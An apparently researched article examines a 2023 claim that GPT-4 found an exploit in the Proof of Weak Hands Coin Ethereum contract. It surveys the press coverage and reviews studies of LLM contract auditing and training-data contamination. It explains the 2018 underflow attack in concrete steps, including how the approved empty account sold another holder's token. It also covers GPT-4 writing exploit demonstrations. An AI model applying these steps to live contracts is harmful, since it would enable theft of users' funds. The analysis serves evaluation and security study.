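# Conor Grogan's March 2023 thread on GPT-4 and a vulnerable Ethereum contract

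## What Grogan posted and how it was reported

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, on 14 March 2023. The same day Conor Grogan, director of product strategy and business operations at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 had found security flaws in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and a way to exploit them, after he gave it the code. Unchained (2023), the crypto news outlet that reported the thread most fully, identified the program as Proof of Weak Hands Coin, a token from which attackers had taken 866 ether within days of its launch in January 2018. Grogan mentioned the hack in a follow-up post. People replying to him soon asked whether GPT-4 had worked out the flaw from the code or had been trained on descriptions of it.

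The program was a smart contract, which is code on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to its own rules. It runs when certain conditions are met, with no intermediary (DailyCoin, *AI, Kill Switches and Smart Contracts*, 2023). Developers usually cannot change a contract after deploying it, so a mistake can remain in the code while the contract holds money. In October 2023, Philip Martin, who led security at Coinbase, told Fortune that "massive, immutable, interrelated smart contracts" were storing tens of billions of dollars.

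The code is public because the computers that maintain Ethereum each run the contract and compare results, which they could not do if the program were hidden from them. Many developers also publish a version that humans can read, partly so that buyers can check what they are putting money into. Because thieves can read the code too, projects often pay security specialists to review it in an audit, normally before the contract holds money. Auditors look for flaws that would allow an exploit, a sequence of actions that makes the program do something its developers did not intend, such as letting someone withdraw other people's funds. Grogan could run his experiment simply by copying the code from the internet and pasting it into a chat window.

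GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next in a text. It accepts text and images and produces text. In its announcement, quoted in Benzinga's *Coinbase's Conor Grogan Dumps Ethereum Contract Into OpenAI GPT-4* (2023), OpenAI described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but at human level on various professional and academic tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its account of the model's risks, rates GPT-4's cybersecurity capabilities as "not vastly superior to previous generations" of language models.

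GPT-4's training cutoff at release, the date after which its training data contained little or nothing, was September 2021, more than three and a half years after the hack. Anything written about the theft in between could have entered the training data, and an answer from memory can look exactly like an answer from analysis.

### The thread

Grogan's first post was three sentences long, with screenshots of GPT-4's answer. It began, "I dumped a live Ethereum contract into GPT-4." A second post, embedded in ForkLog's *GPT-4 Identifies Vulnerability in Ethereum-based Smart Contract* (2023), linked to the contract, so anyone could look up the code and try the same thing. Grogan did not explain in the opening post how he had picked this contract or how many attempts he had made, which matters because he was presenting a single example. *Can ChatGPT Audit Smart Contracts?*, an article by Luna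 Tong for the auditing firm Zellic, called examples of this kind on Twitter "cherry-picked". The article does not name Grogan, but Tong had posted one of the examples.

"Live" is technically accurate, since a contract's code normally stays on the blockchain, where anyone can call it, even after thieves have emptied the contract. But a reader who stopped at the first post would probably have pictured a contract in current use, with customers' money at stake.

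Grogan then claimed that GPT-4 had, "in an instant", highlighted a number of vulnerabilities and "surface areas" open to exploitation. Surface areas are the parts of a program that outsiders can reach. The screenshots support the claim that GPT-4 listed vulnerabilities. According to Unchained, its answer included several problems, among them a function that goes wrong if somebody enters an amount larger than the total supply of tokens. The screenshots don't show how quickly GPT-4 answered, but there is little reason to doubt Grogan's word that it was fast, because a chatbot answers in seconds or minutes and a human audit commonly takes days or weeks. The firm Salus Security judged some of the listed problems to be false positives, which are reported flaws that are not real or that nobody can exploit.

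Grogan made his strongest claim in the third sentence, where he wrote that GPT-4 "then verified a specific way I could exploit the contract". In security work, verifying an exploit usually means running it on a private copy of the blockchain and checking that the money moves. SCONE-bench, a test that the AI company Anthropic built later, counts an exploit only if running the script raises the attacker's balance by a set minimum. At release, GPT-4 could write text but could not run code, so "verified" can mean only that it described the route in writing and said it would work. Unchained reported more cautiously that the chatbot had "outlined" a way to exploit the contract, in line with the apparent course of the 2018 theft, which had already shown that the contract could be exploited. Grogan's phrasing also leaves it unclear whether he or the model proposed the route.

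The screenshots ended with the conclusion, quoted by Coinlive (2023), that the contract "should not be used" because it "contains critical vulnerabilities and is based on an illegal scheme". This advice was sound, but it came five years too late for the people who had bought the token. Only the claim about vulnerabilities is a security finding. The token's promoters had openly advertised a "self-sustaining ponzi scheme", so someone who knew the publicity could have concluded that the scheme was illegal without reading the code.

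Grogan then disclosed that attackers had hacked this contract in 2018 through the vulnerabilities GPT-4 had pointed out, which Unchained confirmed from accounts of the original incident. The disclosure supported his case by showing that at least one of the listed flaws was real and serious, which readers without training in contract code could not otherwise have known. But it also weakened his case, because the correct answer had been available online for years before GPT-4's training cutoff, as Sam Ragsdale, an engineer at the investment firm a16z, and others pointed out.

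Grogan ended by predicting that AI would eventually make smart contracts safer and easier to build. He called safety and ease of building "two of the biggest impediments to mass adoption", evidently meaning the current lack of them. His forecast was about AI in general and did not depend on the result of one test. It fits new contracts better than old ones, because a developer can fix a flaw found before deployment but usually can't fix one found afterwards, when a thief using the same chatbot could still exploit it. Grogan's own example was a contract already deployed.

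### The coverage

Word of the test first spread through a Twitter thread by Linus Ekenstam, posting as linusekenstam, that listed "incredible things" people were doing with GPT-4. Ekenstam opened the thread by remarking that less than three and a half hours had passed since the release. His early entries included a version of the video game Pong made in under a minute, a demonstration of drug discovery, and Grogan "using GPT4 to find issues in a live ethereum contract". The entry on Grogan did not mention the 2018 hack. It comes before the post in which Ekenstam promised to keep adding examples, which places the test within hours of the release. Freethink's *7 creative ways people are already using GPT-4* drew on Ekenstam's feed the next day but left out the contract, covering games, a dating service and a website built from a sketch on a napkin instead.

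The crypto press was far more interested. Benzinga reported the story on the morning of 15 March, and the Russian-language outlet ForkLog carried it in an English edition. In the Chinese-language press, ChainCatcher's *Coinbase executive* (2023) appeared early that afternoon, and the Taiwanese site of United Daily News reprinted 鏈新聞's *GPT-4除了聰明還能防駭客！* (2023) ("Besides being smart, GPT-4 can also keep hackers out!"). The exchange Binance relayed another item from the Chinese outlet TechFlow. Beosin, a blockchain security firm, published a longer article, *OpenAI launched the "game-changing" product GPT-4* (2023), on 16 March.

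These last four texts describe the thread in nearly the same sentences and in the same order, including a remark that another contract Grogan had tried was too long for the model. They look like copies of one news item, and they add nothing to the evidence for what GPT-4 did. They also change the meaning in two small ways. Grogan's "verified" became a statement that the AI had *demonstrated* how to carry out the attack. "Live" became 實時, "real-time", in 鏈新聞, and Beosin and Binance also have a "real-time" contract in English. The phrase appears in the headline of CryptoRank's copy of a report by the outlet Coincu, *ChatGPT-4 Uncovers Real-time Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*. Someone who read only that headline might think GPT-4 had been watching the blockchain and catching attacks as they happened, when it had read a page of old code.

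Other outlets got Grogan's position wrong. International Business Times' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4 AI Model That Outsmarts Humans* called him a "former Coinbase director" and dated the post to Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Some Chinese reports also give Wednesday, 15 March, but it was already Wednesday in Beijing when he posted. BitPinas' *ChatGPT-4 Detects Exploits in Ethereum Smart Contracts, Ex-Coinbase Chief Reveals* called him a former chief. He was a current employee and had never been the company's chief.

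Varinder Singh's CoinGape article, *ChatGPT-4 Can’t Handle Complex Smart Contracts, Says Blockchain Security Firm* (2023), made the opposite mistake of presenting Coinbase as the tester. Singh wrote that "the team tested" the model, under a heading that named Coinbase. Grogan wrote the whole thread in the first person singular, and nothing in it suggests that the company's security staff took part. This error is worse than a wrong job title, because a test by the security department of a large exchange would deserve more trust than one employee's experiment on release day.

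Sneha Singh's TechStory article, *GPT-4 found vulnerabilities in Ethereum smart contracts immediately* (2023), followed Coinlive's almost paragraph by paragraph but introduced errors in the rewording. It attributed the model's verdict on the contract to Grogan, with the words "Grogan added", and reported that commenters had complained that Grogan, not GPT-4, was listing known problems. CryptoRank stated that the version in the test had turned out to be ChatGPT 3.5. It gave no source, so the claim carries little weight, and the other reports all identify the model as GPT-4.

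These slips affected a reader's judgement of Grogan's result less than the omission of two facts did: thieves had already exploited the contract, and GPT-4 might have learned of it in training.

| Report | Said that attackers had already hacked the contract? | Carried the training-data objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchained | Yes, with the contract's name and the sum | Yes, from Ragsdale |
| Coinlive | Yes | Yes, with the September 2021 cutoff |
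| ForkLog | Yes | No |
| International Business Times | Yes | No |
| ChainCatcher | Yes | No |
| Benzinga | No | No |

Of the fourteen news items and articles on Grogan's test named so far, eleven reported the hack outright. DailyCoin wrote vaguely that the contract "had been reported back in 2018", and Benzinga and the CoinGape article left the hack out. Only four carried the objection, and one of those was TechStory's rewrite of Coinlive. Beosin came close to raising it when it quoted OpenAI on the September 2021 cutoff and GPT-4's reasoning errors, but it did not point out that the 2018 hack predated the cutoff. Most outlets evidently took the hack as confirmation that GPT-4 had correctly identified the flaw. International Business Times generalized from this single contract, claiming in its headline that GPT-4 "can easily identify exploits".

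The most measured comments came from firms that audit contracts, which had expertise but also a business to protect. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, said after a simple trial that GPT-4 would probably give correct recommendations on simple code, could not handle complex contracts, and might serve as an aid to auditors. CoinGape based its headline on the claim about complex contracts. Beosin argued that ChatGPT could not replace expert audits or formal verification, and advertised its own verification tool in the same article.

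On 22 March, *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) described Toucan, an experimental tool that the auditing firm Trail of Bits had built on language models. The firm's engineers had begun much as Grogan did. They took contracts in which humans had already found vulnerabilities and asked Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for writing code, to find them again. With enough work on the prompts, it could. But the finished tool failed often and in ways that were hard to predict, even on code of average size. Trail of Bits warned that its assessment did not meet the standards of scientific research, but the firm had at least taken the step that Grogan's thread left out.

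## The contract, the 2018 hack and GPT-4's answer

The code that Grogan gave GPT-4 began as an experiment by Jochen Hoenicke, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg. He wrote a "Ponzi Token" for Ropsten, a practice version of Ethereum on which ether had no value. Hoenicke explained in *Ponzi Token* that fees from later investors would pay the early ones, and he advised readers not to invest. In January 2018 other people copied the code, changed some settings and launched it on the real network as Proof of Weak Hands Coin. *Analysis of the Proof of Weak Hands Coin ponzi hack*, a reconstruction posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, attributes the launch to users of the message board 4chan. Hoenicke wrote afterwards that he had not known of the launch and had never audited the code properly.

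Buyers sent ether to the contract and received newly created tokens. Each purchase raised the price and each sale lowered it. The contract took a fee on purchases and shared it among the token holders, which rewarded them for keeping their tokens while new buyers kept coming. In the copy of the code that borisd (2018) posted on GitHub, the fee is 10 percent of each purchase, although the comment beside it, from Hoenicke's version, still gives 5 percent. The scheme itself earned nothing, so holders could profit only from other holders' losses.

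People bought in anyway, some of them for fun. *So I tried buying the ridiculous POWH coin*, a post by one buyer, praised the jokes on the token's website and the honesty of the premise. Less than two days later, the buyer added a note saying that the coin had collapsed. By the third day the contract had taken in about 1,000 ether, then worth over $1 million, though Iwan Spillebeen's *ICO / Token Review* says this took only 24 hours. Then somebody withdrew 866 ether, worth about $800,000. Bitburner's *Proof of Weak Hands (PoWH) Coin hacked, 866 eth stolen*, posted within hours of the theft, says this was everything the contract held at the time.

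The investors' money was long gone by March 2023, but the contract was still live because nobody had the power to remove the code. The copy that borisd posted contains lines for an owner and for a function to destroy the contract, but the developers had disabled both. One of the original developers had meanwhile joined a new team, which fixed the code and relaunched it as PoWH3D.

### How the flaw worked

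The contract stores each account's balance as a whole number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1, counted in units of a billionth of a billionth of a token. The developers used a version of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, in which a subtraction that goes below zero wraps round to the top of the range. This is an integer underflow, though many descriptions of the hack loosely call it an overflow. SolidityScan's *Integer Overflow and Underflow in Smart Contracts* compares the effect to a car's odometer, which returns to zero after its highest reading. An underflow is like turning the odometer backwards from all zeros to all nines.

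The developers had included a check against selling tokens that one does not own. It failed because of the way the contract handled permission. Like most tokens on Ethereum, Proof of Weak Hands Coin let an account holder authorize another account to move some of their tokens. A holder sold tokens by sending them to the contract's own address. When somebody sold tokens on another account's behalf, three functions ran in turn:

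1. `transferFrom` checked that the owner of the tokens had authorized the caller to move that amount.
2. `transferTokens` checked that the account the tokens came from, labelled `_from` in the code, held enough of them. If they were going to the contract itself, it called `sell`.
3. `sell` worked out the price, reduced the total supply and subtracted the amount from the balance of the caller, labelled `msg.sender`.

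The mistake was in the last step, where `transferTokens` passed the amount to `sell` but left out `_from`, so the contract checked one account's balance and subtracted from another's. When people sold their own tokens, the two accounts were the same and the result was correct, which may be why nobody noticed the error before launch.

Suppose account A holds 10 units, account B holds none, and 1,000 units exist in total. A authorizes B to move 1 unit, and B sends that unit from A to the contract. Both checks pass because B has permission and A has enough units. The contract then subtracts 1 from B's balance of 0, and the result wraps around to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷.

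| | Before the sale | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's balance | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B's balance | 0 | 0 | 2²⁵⁶ − 1 |
| Total supply | 1,000 | 999 | 999 |

B now owns far more units than exist. The contract's price formula pays out the entire reserve to anyone who sells as many units as the total supply, so B can empty it.

Anyone with a web browser can check the central step. In *Hacking an Ethereum Smart Contract*, a classroom exercise by Sam Bowne on samsclass.info, students paste the 306 lines of code into an online programming tool and run the contract on a simulated blockchain. They put in 50 ether from one account and 1 ether from another, authorize an empty third account, and make the faulty sale. The third account's balance jumps from zero to a number beginning with 115, which matches the arithmetic. The exercise stops before anyone withdraws the money.

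From version 0.8.0 on, Solidity tests every such subtraction. If the result would fall below zero, the transaction reverts, meaning it stops and leaves no changes behind. A developer can turn the test off for a block of code, but has to do so deliberately. Before that version, careful developers used a library of checked arithmetic such as SafeMath, but this contract did not use one. Either protection would have prevented the theft, though not corrected the mix-up between accounts. A caller who owned enough tokens would still have lost their own instead of the ones they had permission to sell.

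A later version of the exercise on samsclass.info stops the attack by replacing the call to `sell` with an instruction to revert. That would also make every ordinary sale fail, because they all pass through the same line. A proper repair would pass `_from` to `sell` and make the subtraction there.

### The record of the theft

The attacker used two accounts, much as in the example. One bought some tokens and authorized the other, which was empty. According to *Analysis of the Proof of Weak Hands Coin ponzi hack*, which identifies the transactions, the empty account then called `transferFrom` with the value 1. After the underflow, the attacker sold some of the imaginary tokens. A sale only credited the seller inside the contract, so the attacker needed another transaction to withdraw the 866 ether.

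Other descriptions of the hack differ from this record in several ways. bitburner wrote that the hackers entered the largest possible integer. That could not have been the first step, because no account held that many tokens yet and the balance check would have blocked the request. The underflow produced the enormous number. bitburner may have seen it in a later transfer, since the post links to the same final withdrawal and to a transaction that the reconstruction does not list.

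Hoenicke guessed that thieves had taken at least 2,000 ether, and *Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection Technique*, a 2022 survey, also gives about 2,000. But the withdrawal was 866 ether, and a contract that had collected around 1,000 could hardly have lost 2,000. *Flint for Safer Smart Contracts* (Schrans, Hails and colleagues, 2019) puts the loss at about $476,000 and blames an overflow after an addition, but the code performs a subtraction. Master The Crypto's *Top 5 Cryptocurrency Hacks in 2018* dates the theft to 28 January and values it at over $950,000. It credits the theft to a "white hat", a hacker who breaks into systems to protect them, yet also calls the ether stolen. Spillebeen places the collapse in early February. The differences between the dollar figures matter little, because the price of ether was moving quickly and writers converted the sum at different rates.

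### GPT-4's answer against the code

The finding that supposedly matched the hack concerned amounts larger than the total supply. Unchained described it as an "integer overflow", which is a loose name for the right type of bug. But the condition doesn't fit the theft, because the attacker entered 1.

In the contract as launched, the balance check already blocks the case that Unchained describes. A comment in the code states that the total supply equals the sum of all balances, and the functions for buying and selling keep it that way until the first underflow. The comment also appears in the complete code of a near-identical sister contract, Etherscan's *ProofOfWeakHands (POWH)* (2018). If the balances add up to the supply, no account can hold more than the supply, so an attempt to sell more than that fails before `sell` runs. One function, `getEtherForTokens`, accepts an oversized number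 without any check. Anyone can call it to see what a given number of tokens would fetch. A number above the total supply makes its arithmetic wrap round too, but the call moves no ether.

If GPT-4 was confused, the mistake is easy to understand, because `sell` contains two unprotected subtractions on consecutive lines. The first reduces the total supply and the second reduces the caller's balance. The condition that Unchained reported applies to the first, but the attacker exploited the second. A developer who followed the warning literally would have barred sales of more than the total supply, which would not have stopped the attacker's sale of a single unit.

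GPT-4 may instead have been describing the second stage of the attack, and Unchained's summary may have left out the first. By the second stage, the underflow has given an account its enormous balance, so the balance check no longer prevents an oversized sale. Hoenicke described the bug's effect similarly: "you can sell more tokens than there are in existence". Unchained did consider GPT-4's route a match for the 2018 exploit, but it described that exploit only as a flawed transfer function and an integer overflow, so quite different routes could have seemed to match.

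Even if GPT-4 named the right function, this would not show that it had found the mismatch between the two accounts. A contract written in early Solidity is full of additions and subtractions that could in principle wrap round, and a reader who noticed only the version number at the top of the file could warn about all of them. To find this flaw, a reader has to follow a sale through three functions, keep track of whose tokens are moving, and notice that `_from` has disappeared by the last step. Hoenicke missed it in his own code. SolidityScan had the whole story available, but it first places the underflow in the function that grants permission, which contains no arithmetic, and only then explains the faulty subtraction correctly.

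Only the exact wording of Grogan's screenshots can show how much GPT-4 got right, particularly the steps it gave for the exploit. If GPT-4's instructions were to authorize an empty account and use it to sell another account's token, it had identified the real flaw, whether by analysis or from memory. If they were to enter a huge number, the attack would have failed at the balance check, and the answer would have been closer to bitburner's mistaken explanation than to the code. The closing verdict that Coinlive quoted fits either answer. So does ForkLog's report that the 2018 hackers had used the flaw GPT-4 flagged, since ForkLog was repeating Grogan's own post.

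### Salus Security and the model version

Salus Security, a contract auditor that later tested GPT-4 more systematically, reportedly found false positives in the model's list. The only account found of this criticism is secondhand, in a Coincu article that CryptoRank republished. The article does not say which findings Salus rejected or why. It adds that GPT-4's answer was closer to "vulnerability enumeration" than to analysis and gave no solid help with an audit, but does not make clear whether Salus also thought so. Searches in English and Chinese found no statement by Salus itself.

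The criticism is still plausible. If GPT-4 presented the oversized sale as a way into the untouched contract, that finding was a false positive. An auditor can discard a few false positives, so they need not make such a list useless, but checking them takes time. They would also have misled a reader who couldn't check them and took Grogan's disclosure of the hack as confirmation of every item.

The same article says, without giving a source, that Grogan used the older ChatGPT 3.5. This is unconfirmed and conflicts with the article's own headline and summary, which say "ChatGPT-4". A mix-up is conceivable, since paying ChatGPT users could switch between the two models. If Grogan did use 3.5, a weaker model produced whatever the answer got right, and the thread is not evidence about GPT-4.

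## Did GPT-4 analyse the code or remember the hack?

Unchained reported that Sam Ragsdale, the a16z engineer, suggested GPT-4's answer came from a Medium post that a developer had written at the time of the theft. Another user thought it "a low bar" to ask a chatbot to debug code that people had discussed "in depth, publicly, on the internet". A user called TwoBags, whose reply Coinlive quoted, wrote that GPT-4 "is aware of this exact contract" and of how attackers had hacked it. TwoBags added that the model might be less accurate on a contract it had never seen, or one whose flaw nobody had published.

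These replies show that the answer could have been in GPT-4's training data, but not that it was there or that GPT-4 was repeating it. OpenAI did not disclose exactly what it had trained the model on, so TwoBags was guessing. GPT-4's apparent mistake about the attack doesn't settle the matter either, because some published explanations had made a similar mistake, which GPT-4 could have learned from them.

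If a model's training data contain a test's questions or answers, a correct answer may come from recall rather than analysis. Researchers call this problem data contamination, or data leakage.

### What could have produced the answer

GPT-4 could have recalled what people had written about this contract. It could also have recognized a common type of bug, since programmers had warned about unprotected arithmetic in Solidity for years. Or it could have reasoned about the code as if it were unfamiliar, following a sale from function to function until it reached the subtraction from the wrong account. Recall would not help a developer with a new contract. Recognition could still help, because developers repeat old mistakes, but finding an unusual flaw would require reasoning.

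All three methods could lead to a warning about integer overflow, so Grogan could not tell from one prompt which GPT-4 had used. Some variations on his experiment could have distinguished between them. The table gives the result to expect from a model that relied on one method alone.

| Variation | Recall of this hack | Recognition of a common bug | Reasoning about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the contract's name but no code | Describes the flaw | Cannot describe it | Cannot describe it |
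| Correct the faulty subtraction and submit the code again | May still report the old flaw | May still warn of overflow | Explains that the attack no longer works |
| Submit a new contract that confuses two accounts in a different way | Misses the flaw | Probably misses it | Finds the flaw |

Anyone running these variations would have to repeat each one, because the model's answers vary between attempts. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, submitted 50 contracts to ChatGPT five times each with the same prompt. ChatGPT gave the same verdicts all five times for only 29 of them.

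### The Euler attempt

Grogan did try a contract that had been hacked much more recently. According to ChainCatcher, he gave GPT-4 the code of Euler, a smart-contract lending service that thieves had robbed that week, but the code was too long for the model to process.

This would have been a better test, because GPT-4's training data could not have included an explanation of a theft in March 2023. The data might have included the faulty function itself, but only if Euler's developers added it before the cutoff. A correct answer would therefore have been good evidence of recognition or reasoning, provided that Grogan's prompt didn't give the flaw away. A wrong answer would have been weaker evidence, because auditors also miss flaws in long contracts.

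A few months later, David, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, ran tests of this kind on two contracts. Attackers had exploited both so recently that the researchers assumed the models had not been trained on any account of the hacks. The SafeMoon token's contract let anyone destroy other people's holdings, and GPT-4 found that flaw with a single prompt. Level Finance's contract let users claim the same reward repeatedly because it overwrote the record of past claims instead of adding to it. GPT-4 found this flaw on the second query.

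The SafeMoon flaw is a familiar type, a powerful function that anyone can call, so GPT-4 could have found it by recognising the pattern. Level Finance is better evidence of reasoning, since GPT-4 had to notice what the code did to a running total. But David and colleagues already knew where the flaws were, and they describe "carefully guiding the model". They asked it to look for logic errors that could lose money and then to review the functions one by one. The two successes show that GPT-4 could sometimes find a flaw without having read about the hack, but not how often it would do so for someone who did not already know where the flaw was.

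### Puzzles from before and after the cutoff

Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at the security firm OpenZeppelin tested GPT-4 on a larger set of old and new code. They used Ethernaut, an online game in which each level is a contract with a deliberate weakness for the player to exploit. Many players publish their solutions. GPT-4 solved 19 of the 23 levels that the firm says came out before the training cutoff, and 1 of the 5 that came out later.

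The samples are small, but chance does not explain the gap very well. If the cutoff made no difference and the 20 solved levels were distributed at random among the 28, the probability that at most one of the five newer levels would be solved is about 1.5 percent. I calculated this with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

The count of successes is somewhat generous. The testers began by asking whether the contract contained a vulnerability, but two of the successes also needed follow-up questions. On level 16, GPT-4 proposed a working attack only after they asked whether it could change "the library address", which is a large part of the solution. If both assisted successes count as failures, the probability rises to about 4 percent at most. Blockworks' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Shows Limited Success in ID’ing Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* overstates this help by reporting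 that an expert had to give extra prompts for the problems GPT-4 solved. Wakabayashi and colleagues say their opening question was sometimes enough.

Difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. Among the older levels, GPT-4 failed 3, 14, 21 and 23. Its success rate therefore began to fall before the cutoff, from 18 of the first 20 levels to one of the last three before the cutoff, and it solved only one of the five after it. Later levels may be harder, or players may have had less time to publish solutions to them before OpenAI collected its data. Human success rates on each level would help to decide between these explanations, but Wakabayashi and colleagues do not report any.

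They considered published solutions "a likely explanation" for GPT-4's success on the older levels. Its failures suggest that its recall was patchy at best. On level 21, a shop, GPT-4 insisted that nobody could buy the item below the asking price, even after the testers asked for an attack that would do so. On level 3, it spotted a weak source of random numbers but could not explain how to predict them. It seems to have recognised the type of bug without understanding how to exploit it. On level 24, one of the newer levels, it invented a vulnerability and denied that an attacker could take over the wallet, which is the level's goal. Mariko Wakabayashi, who led OpenZeppelin's work on machine learning, told Blockworks that there was no "reliable reasoning" behind the answers.

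### Small examples and larger programs

Luna Tong, the Zellic author who had called such Twitter examples cherry-picked, used a contract short enough to read in a minute. It held deposits and gave depositors credit tokens they could later exchange for their money. Its two-line withdrawal function never checked that the tokens were genuine, so an attacker could mint fake ones and use them to withdraw other people's deposits.

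GPT-4 missed this in all ten attempts. In one, it reported missing input checks, which was the right type of problem, but pointed to a harmless case. In another, it identified the right function but described a bug that didn't matter. Tong then pasted in one function at a time and told GPT-4 to treat inputs from outsiders as potentially malicious, but this didn't help.

If GPT-4 had a one-in-four chance of finding the bug, it would still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The more important limit is that all ten attempts used the same contract. Tong does not explain why that contract was chosen, and an author can cherry-pick a failure as easily as a success. Still, Grogan's and Tong's examples together rule out any simple claim that GPT-4 could or could not find critical flaws in short contracts.

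The auditing firm Trail of Bits had meanwhile found that small examples can be misleading. Its published figures are for Codex, the older OpenAI model. After careful work on the prompt, the firm's tool passed six of seven tests on whether somebody could change a contract's owner, each with fewer than 50 lines of code. Slight changes to those tests usually made the prompt fail. On eight programs of more than 300 lines, the tool reported 15 possible changes of owner, four of them false positives. It found integer overflows in 10 of 11 small examples, with one false positive, but on five larger contracts, six of its 12 reports were wrong. The engineers suspected that some of the small tests had been in Codex's training data, and they warned that it is "very easy to delude yourself" with a prompt that works on one or a few examples.

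The engineers had only a few days to try GPT-4 by hand before publishing. They judged it considerably better at Solidity than GPT-3.5. But they found it unable to reason about relationships between functions in general, and worse than Codex at understanding integer overflow. The flaw in Proof of Weak Hands Coin involved both, so if their impression was right, GPT-4 was unlikely to have worked out the whole 2018 attack from the code alone.

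### Forty percent of the flaws

Besides their two case studies, David and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude on 52 contracts and services that attackers had already exploited, with losses of nearly $1 billion. For each contract, they asked about 38 types of vulnerability, one at a time, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Their headline result of 40 percent combines the two models, which correctly identified the type of vulnerability in 58 of a possible 146 cases. The models also produced 1,318 false positives.

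GPT-4 alone identified 32 of the 73 known flaws. By the researchers' baseline, random answers would have identified about 36, though with more false positives. GPT-4 answered yes to 44 percent of the questions where the flaw was present and 40 percent of those where it was absent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who followed up every "yes" would have found one known flaw for every 24 answers checked.

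David and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on accounts of these attacks. Any such training helped little, at least when the prompt left no room to explain an answer. This weakens the assumption in some replies to Grogan that a model trained on accounts of a hack will recognize it in the code.

To avoid contamination, the researchers also wrote five new contracts and inserted flaws into them. GPT-4 found 59 of the 75 flaws when each contract had 15, or 78.7 percent, a figure the researchers call "remarkable" in their summary. It found two of the ten flaws when each contract had two, and gave 38 false positives. Contracts that developers are about to launch probably resemble the second set more closely, since few would contain 15 types of flaw. GPT-4 found six of those ten flaws when the researchers let it answer freely, but they did not count the false positives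 in that trial.

### Why two tests gave opposite results

Tests like these usually measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, in this technical sense, is the share of real flaws that the model reports. If a contract has ten flaws and a model reports five, four of them correctly, its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 40 percent. A model can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious, but this usually lowers its precision.

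Salus Security, the firm that reportedly found false positives in Grogan's screenshots, later published its own test of GPT-4, Du and Tang's *Evaluation of ChatGPT's Smart Contract Auditing Capabilities Based on Chain of Thought* (2024). GPT-4 gave very few false positives in that test but missed many real vulnerabilities, so it had high precision and low recall. Chen and colleagues had earlier found low precision and high recall.

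| | Du and Tang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 35 | 142 |
| Flaws | 732 that researchers had inserted | Flaws in real contracts, labelled by type |
| What GPT-4 had to report | Type and exact location | Type only |
| Precision | 96.6% | 22.6% |
| Recall | 37.8% | 88.2% |

Much of the difference comes from the test data. Du and Tang's contracts had about 21 inserted flaws each, so a model that pointed out only a few would miss most of them. Chen and colleagues asked about nine types of flaw in contracts averaging about 100 lines. GPT-4 only had to name the right type to be counted as detecting a flaw, but it could raise a false alarm for every type that was absent.

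The prompts mattered too. Du and Tang required a line number for each finding, which probably discouraged vague warnings. Chen and colleagues let the model write freely, then used a second session to turn its answer into a yes or no for each type of flaw. They also tried a fixed answer format with the older GPT-3.5. On the same contracts, its precision on arithmetic flaws was 92 percent with the fixed format and 25.8 percent without it. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4, and Du and Tang's had a training cutoff of April 2023.

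The results for arithmetic flaws are the most relevant to Grogan's example. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 flagged such a flaw in 96 percent of the contracts that had one and in 37 percent of those that did not, so a warning raised the odds of a real flaw by a factor of only about 2.6. A third of GPT-4's false positives came from giving too much weight to protective code, such as the SafeMath library. It sometimes flagged SafeMath as missing from contracts that did no arithmetic. Proof of Weak Hands Coin did not use SafeMath, so GPT-4 might have flagged an overflow there even if it had not followed the code.

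When Du and Tang required an exact location, GPT-4 found only 12 of 104 overflows and underflows. It found all 105 cases of misuse of `tx.origin`, a term that anyone can find by searching the code. This suggests that GPT-4 was much better at spotting a telltale word than at checking what a calculation did. It also found only 8 of 60 flaws that human auditors had reported in eight projects.

Du and Tang's last experiment bears on Grogan's claim that GPT-4 had "verified" an exploit. They told GPT-4 what was wrong with ten contracts and asked it for code to demonstrate each flaw. Six of the ten demonstrations earned full marks. Without such a hint, GPT-4 correctly explained a flaw in one contract, and the explanation would have convinced a reader who did not test the code, but the code put the crucial step of the attack in a function that never ran.

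### Who ran the tests

OpenZeppelin, Zellic, Trail of Bits and Salus all sell audits, so they had reason to welcome evidence that customers still needed them, and their choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Wakabayashi and colleagues told people in the industry that "your job is safe!", and Tong ended by inviting readers to hire Zellic. But Trail of Bits spent four months trying to make a language model useful to its own auditors, and would have profited from succeeding. The university researchers also found many false positives, although OpenAI had given David and colleagues free use of GPT-4 for their main experiment.

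Contamination is harder to discount because it can affect an honest test without the testers knowing. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They give the share with data leakage as 57 percent in one passage, but their detailed count is 47 papers, or 65 percent. For 27 of the 47, they considered leakage likely but had no direct evidence. Only ten of the 47 discussed the problem.

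Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of leakage by training a small model to detect vulnerabilities and adding a fifth of the test questions to its training data. The model's score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

They then looked for signs of memorization in seven other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public collection of vulnerable code, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. So something being on the internet does not prove that a model has memorized it, which is a point in Grogan's favour. But Ragsdale's explanation required GPT-4 to remember only the gist of a post about one notorious contract, not to reproduce it word for word.

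Evertz and colleagues recommend testing models on material from after the models' training cutoff. If the material spans the cutoff, they suggest comparing results from before and after it, as OpenZeppelin did. For older material, such as a contract hacked in 2018, they recommend testing directly for memorization.

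## Later models on contracts hacked after their training

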